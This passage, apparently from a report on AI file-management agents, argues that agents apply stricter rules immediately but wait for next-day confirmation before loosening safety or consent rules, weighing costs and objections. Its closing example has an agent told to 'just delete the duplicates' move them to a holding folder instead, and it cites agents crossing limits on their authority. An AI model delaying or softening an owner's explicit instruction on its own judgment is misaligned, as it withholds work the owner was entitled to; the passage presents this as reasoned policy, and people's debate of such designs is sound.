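The record also needs a policy for changes that people request during a run. Under one proposal, the agent would apply a stricter rule as soon as the person asks for it. If the person wants to loosen a rule that protects safety or someone's consent, the agent would wait until they confirm the change later, for example the next morning. Other rules, such as those about file names, could change immediately in either direction. None of the studies above tested a policy like this, so the case for it is based on argument.

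The main argument concerns the cost of being wrong. Suppose that keeping the old rule until tomorrow means 20 extra questions, at 1 point each, for an owner who has truly changed their mind. Let p be the chance that they will want the old rule back tomorrow, and L the expected loss if the agent has dropped it by then. Waiting is better when:

p × L > (1 − p) × 20

Waiting makes sense only when p is above 67% if the rule protects against one misfiled document, worth 10 points, but that threshold drops to 2% if the rule protects the only copy of a contract, worth 1,000 points.

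People ask to loosen a rule when it annoys them, which is also when they are likely to have stopped paying attention, as Anthropic's testers did after dozens of permission requests. If irritation were enough to remove a safeguard, an agent could get any permission by annoying the user with enough trivial questions. The warehouse software, which could only loosen rules, had the opposite asymmetry.

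A serious objection is that the folder belongs to the owner, who may have excellent reasons for wanting the change now. Rules that are easy to tighten and hard to loosen will also pile up, and people who are fed up with them may turn off every safeguard at once. A confirmation the next morning can become one more box to click.

It is not always clear whether a change in preference loosens or tightens a rule. "Delete old payroll files without asking" gives less protection against losing data but more against leaking it. Tightening a rule can also cause harm. An agent that obeys "stop moving things" halfway through a move may leave broken links, so it may have to finish or undo the step first.

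These objections apply mainly to a broad version of the policy. The policy is easier to defend if it covers only the few rules that guard against irreversible loss or give another person a say. Tang and colleagues found damage that was hard to reverse in only 11 of their 16,118 episodes, and most of those involved an agent crossing an explicit limit on its authority, for example by finalising a release without confirmation. That count covers only failures that users noticed and complained about, but it suggests that a delay for a short list of rules could prevent much of the worst damage without disrupting ordinary work.

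Urgent cases need an exception. The owner could allow a specific deletion immediately, as long as the permission names the files and expires when the run ends. A lasting change to the rule would still have to wait.

### The owner's next two folders

Under this policy, the owner gets most of what they asked for after the first run. The agent can undo renames and moves if it keeps a log, so it immediately stops asking before it renames or moves the owner's files. It still asks before deletions, as the owner wanted. It keeps asking Maria about her files, since the second rule covers only the owner's.

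Suppose the owner loses patience in the third folder and writes, "Just delete the duplicates and stop asking." The agent stops asking and moves 31 apparent duplicates to a holding folder, where the owner can recover them. The next morning it shows the owner the list and points out that two of the files differ from their supposed copies. The owner can then let it delete exact duplicates without asking from now on, and keep the rule for everything else.
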